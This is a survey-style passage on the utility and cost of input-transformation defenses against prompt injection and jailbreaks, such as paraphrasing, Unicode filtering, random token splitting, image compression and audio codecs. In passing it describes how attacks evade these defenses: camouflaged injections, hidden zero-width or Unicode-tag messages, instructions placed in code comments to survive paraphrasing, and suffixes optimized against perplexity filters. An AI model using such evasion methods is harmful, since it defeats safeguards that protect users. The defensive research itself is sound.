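In 2023, Jain and colleagues used AlpacaEval to measure how paraphrasing affects chatbots' performance. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the chatbot wins. Paraphrasing every instruction lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

Part of this loss arose because the paraphraser, ChatGPT, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which could cut off a long instruction.

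Shi and colleagues found no such loss on Gemini 1.5. They combined 1,000 attack-free spam emails with 10 prompts and had an automated judge rate the summaries. Paraphrasing the emails changed the average rating from 0.287 to 0.305 on Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These changes are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically about 0.08.

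Summarization is an easy test for a paraphraser because a summary discards most of an email's wording anyway, so the better result doesn't show that paraphrasing has become harmless. Shi and colleagues expect a significant loss on complicated or detailed prompts, which their data may not have included.

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested three newer models on financial, legal and general documents. Each document contained a prompt injection, either an open command or a false conclusion written in the style of the document. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the documents before the agent read them. The table shows how often the agent completed the user's task, and how many of its 180 attempts ended in a wrong answer rather than a refusal or a very short reply.

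| Agent | Completed, no defense | Completed, paraphrasing | Wrong answers, no defense | Wrong answers, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2% | 78.3% | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 87.2% | 6 | 22 |

Paraphrasing raised task completion on all three models because the injections had been disrupting the agents' work. Llama, for example, refused 39 tasks without a defense and none with paraphrasing, but its wrong answers rose from 6 to 22. Some of these may be on tasks it would otherwise have refused, and others may come from details the paraphraser lost. Pai did not run the agents on clean documents, which would have separated the two explanations.

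### When the wording is the content

A paraphraser preserves meaning only as well as it can identify which details matter. Changing "at least five" to "more than five" barely alters a casual message but can change the answer to a mathematics problem. Rewording a contract can turn an obligation into an option, and changing the spaces at the start of a line of Python can change what the program does.

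Some requests depend on the exact wording of the input. If a user asks for the source of a quotation, the meter of a poem or the spelling mistakes in a letter, the model needs the original text, since a good paraphrase of the letter, for example, would correct the mistakes.

Paraphrasing can also damage prompts that teach a task by example. Suppose a user writes "cat → CAT, dog → DOG, bird →" to get the model to capitalize the next word. A paraphraser might summarize the examples, change their format or simply answer "BIRD". Jain and colleagues suspected that paraphrasing would do more harm to such prompts, but they did not test them. Pai's documents contained no code, so the size of these losses remains unknown.

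A defender could tell the paraphraser to leave code and quotations unchanged. An attacker could then put the malicious instruction inside a code comment or quotation marks, and the paraphraser would copy it exactly.

### Characters that some writing systems need

Stripping invisible characters does almost no harm to most English text, but it can damage text in other writing systems. Graves warns against deleting every zero-width character, because Indic scripts use joiners to control how letters combine. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside many words to keep neighboring letters from joining. The non-joiner is also one of the two characters Graves used to encode hidden messages.

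Many emoji also depend on joiners. A family emoji can consist of a man, a woman and a girl with a zero-width joiner between each pair, so stripping the joiners leaves three separate people. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use Unicode Tags, the other characters Graves used for hidden messages. Stripping the tags turns each into a plain black flag.

Graves recommends filtering the specific patterns that encode messages instead of whole categories of characters. For example, a filter could keep a single joiner between two Hindi letters but remove a run of 90 zero-width characters between two English words. Graves did not measure how much stripping whole categories harms a model's answers.

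### Random splitting across languages

Randomly splitting words lowers a model's performance, though less for strong models than for weak ones. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Jain and colleagues saw AlpacaEval win rates fall from 54.41% to 47.64% on Vicuna and from 53.23% to 48.94% on Guanaco. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 English benchmarks and found that the models that scored higher without random splitting lost less when it was applied.

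English is an unusually easy case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages, using reading, reasoning and mathematics questions. The table gives the average share of its original score that each model lost.

| Model | Test languages | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
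|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much in the multilingual tests, though the two studies used different questions. Ghosh and Jyothi found the largest losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. A tokenizer has one vocabulary for all its languages, and English takes up a large part of it.

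Longer token sequences don't fully explain the loss. Most of it remained when Ghosh and Jyothi chose unusual splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the standard ones. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters.

After training on varied splits, Qwen3's multilingual accuracy with randomly split text rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, even though the training questions were all in English. Its accuracy with standard tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so random splitting still lowered its accuracy by 7 points, or nearly 9%.

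Some unusual ways of splitting text into tokens improve performance. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at describing what a piece of code does from 68.6% to 82.9% by splitting the text into single characters. They also raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping digits from the right. The model's tokenizer normally splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, but grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, so that each group stands for millions, thousands or units.

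Random splitting is unlikely to produce that arithmetic gain, because it breaks up digits unpredictably. Restoring the standard tokens doesn't reduce utility for ordinary text, since the model receives its usual input, but it would undo a helpful grouping that a developer had chosen.

### Photographs, documents and screens

Compression and blur do little harm to captions of everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues measured this with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships in a model's caption with those in captions written by people. For "a black dog on a red sofa", these include the dog, its color and its position. A correct description therefore gets credit even if it uses different words.

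PandaGPT scored about 0.185 without a transformation. The transformations lowered this by 0.003 to 0.014, or 2% to 8% of the original score. More blur lowered the score more, by 0.006, 0.011 and 0.014 at the three settings. Stronger JPEG compression did not consistently lower the score more. The loss was 0.006 at quality 75 but 0.005 at quality 30, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

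Small print rarely matters when a model captions an image, but the answer to a question about an invoice may depend on reading a single digit. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested documents after converting them to grayscale JPEGs at 72 dots per inch and adding a stamp and a header. At that resolution, lowercase letters in ordinary 10-point type are about five pixels tall.

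A vision-language model's combined score on these documents fell 8%, from 0.825 to 0.756. Software that first extracted the text with OCR did much worse. Common words such as "the" made up 34.9% of the text in a typical original but only 23.7% of what OCR recovered from the degraded version, a sign that it misread many words. Low resolution is therefore especially risky for defenses that use OCR to decide what the model receives.

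The same vision-language model's answers scored only 17.6% on real scans of similar resolution. Those scans were dirtier and the documents longer, which made real paperwork harder than the clean simulation.

Checking whether a model can still read a shrunken page may also understate how much capability it loses. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) found that vision-language models recognize more of the text in an image than they can use to answer questions. Resolution determines the size of this gap, and larger models don't close it. Similarly, *VDocRAG* (2025) found that resolution matters more for answering questions about a document than for finding the right document in a collection.

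Better models can lose more from the same transformation. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well models identify the font, size, style and color of printed text, with four choices per question. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate on undistorted images, at 66.7%, but lost up to 17.3 points with blur and up to 10.2 with JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL 8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. Zhou and colleagues think Gemini relies on fine details of the letters, which blur and compression destroy.

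GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8% with mild JPEG compression. However, it had scored 59.9% on undistorted images in the main test, so most of this gain may be variation between runs. Recognizing a font is harder than reading the words, so these losses don't predict how often a model would misread a document.

The closest evidence for screens comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested a shopping agent on web pages. JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. The agent only had to pick a product. A model that has to read a small menu label or follow a thin line on a chart might lose much more accuracy, but none of these studies tested that.

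### Speech and other sounds

For audio, the loss in capability depends mainly on which transformation the defender uses. Zhang and colleagues tested VibeVoice on speech with ordinary noise. Resampling raised its word error rate by 1.4 percentage points and changing the speed raised it by 53.6, while the speech-cleaning models lowered it.

Prescott and colleagues measured sound quality as well as transcription errors. PESQ predicts how listeners would rate a recording, and is 4.64 for a recording identical to the original. STOI predicts how intelligible speech is, with a maximum of 1. The table compares the clean originals with the same recordings after a quiet attack and then compression. The attack alone lowered PESQ to 4.12 but left STOI almost unchanged.

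| Transformation | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.997 |
| MP3 | 1.50 | 0.843 |
| Opus | 1.39 | 0.726 |
| EnCodec | 2.47 | 0.924 |
| DAC | 2.93 | 0.937 |
| Mimi | 3.33 | 0.960 |

The three neural codecs scored well above MP3 and Opus on both measures. The recognizer wav2vec 2.0 got 5.2% of words wrong on attacked speech passed through Mimi, compared with 3.9% on clean speech without a codec. Since an attack should only add errors, Mimi probably raises this recognizer's error rate on clean speech by at most 1.3 percentage points.

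None of these measures shows whether a model can still recognize a speaker, an emotion or a piece of music. Voice conversion, for example, replaces a speaker's voice but keeps the words, so it could make speaker recognition impossible without changing the word error rate. A speech recognizer can also transcribe "that's fine" correctly after compression has removed the cues that the speaker was angry. Resampling can degrade music more than speech, because the shimmer of a cymbal lies largely above the 4 kHz limit of telephone-quality audio.

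### Time, money and computing power

The amount of extra work varies greatly between defenses.

| Defense | Extra work per input |
|---|---|
| Unicode normalization, JPEG compression or resampling | A small calculation that needs no AI model |
| Downscaling an image | Usually less work for the model |
| Spotlighting, as tested on Gemini | About twice as many tokens in the untrusted text |
| Random splitting | More tokens throughout the prompt |
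| Paraphrasing | One model call before the main one |
| Vote over N altered prompts | N answers instead of one, plus a judge |
| Vote over N paraphrases | N rewrites and N answers, plus a judge |
| Diffusion purification | One pass through the diffusion model per step |

Pai estimates that paraphrasing a document with a small commercial model adds one to two seconds and costs $0.001 to $0.003. That is affordable for a single email, but rewriting the 8.8 million passages in the largest collection that Chang and colleagues searched would cost about $9,000 to $26,000 at the same rate.

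The delay may matter more than the price. Shi and colleagues point out that the main model can't start until the paraphraser has finished, whereas a safety classifier can run at the same time. If the paraphraser takes time P, the classifier takes C and the main model takes M, the user waits

- P + M with paraphrasing
- the longer of C and M with a classifier

A model can process several copies of an input in parallel, so voting over them need not take much longer than producing one answer, but the operator still pays for every copy. An 11-way vote over paraphrases requires 22 model calls, not counting the judge. Diffusion steps can't run in parallel, because each step starts from the previous step's output. A purifier that makes 10 copies of an image with 100 steps each runs its network 1,000 times before the classifier runs.

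Longer token sequences also require more computing power. A standard language model compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Spotlighting avoids most of this extra computation by adding tokens only to untrusted text. Shi and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 extra tokens in a typical prompt.

### Transforming only suspicious inputs

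A defender can reduce these costs by using a detector to decide which inputs to transform. Jain and colleagues suggested this for paraphrasing, with a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A gibberish suffix has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A windowed filter measures perplexity over short stretches, such as 10 tokens, so that a long ordinary request doesn't average out the high score of a short suffix.

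Averaged over five models, the windowed filter flagged 9% of harmless AlpacaEval prompts. Rejecting these prompts would make the model much less useful, but paraphrasing them does far less harm. If paraphrasing lowers performance by 10% and the defender applies it to only 9% of harmless prompts, the average loss falls to 0.9%. The defender also avoids 91% of the paraphrasing calls for harmless prompts. The filter adds little computation because the main model can calculate the probabilities as it processes the prompt.

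Paraphrasing only the flagged prompts probably preserves less performance than this estimate suggests. Shi and colleagues note that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and paraphrasing is especially likely to damage such text. If performance on the flagged prompts falls by 40% instead of 10%, the average loss is 3.6%.

Canonicalizing only flagged inputs also leaves the model exposed to any attack the detector misses. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. It detected 75% of the random-token attacks from Beam Search but none of the readable attacks from Actor-Critic or TAP. Paraphrasing every email had stopped nearly all Actor-Critic attacks, but paraphrasing only the flagged emails would have stopped none of them.

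Attackers can also optimize against the filter. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had trouble optimizing a suffix to be both effective and predictable. In the 2025 tests on Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to a perplexity filter succeeded 62% to 75% of the time, with Beam Search at 68%.

Detectors that classify content have similar blind spots. Pai reports that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged none of the injections written in the style of the surrounding document. Lin and colleagues' image purifier did worse when it adjusted its strength to how suspicious each image looked than when it used a fixed strength.

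A defender who uses an input's source to decide whether to paraphrase it doesn't need to recognize an attack. Shi and colleagues, for example, paraphrased every retrieved document but left the user's own request unchanged. This preserves the user's code, examples and exact instructions, and even harmless-looking injections in the documents get paraphrased. It doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, and it still damages retrieved documents whose exact wording matters.
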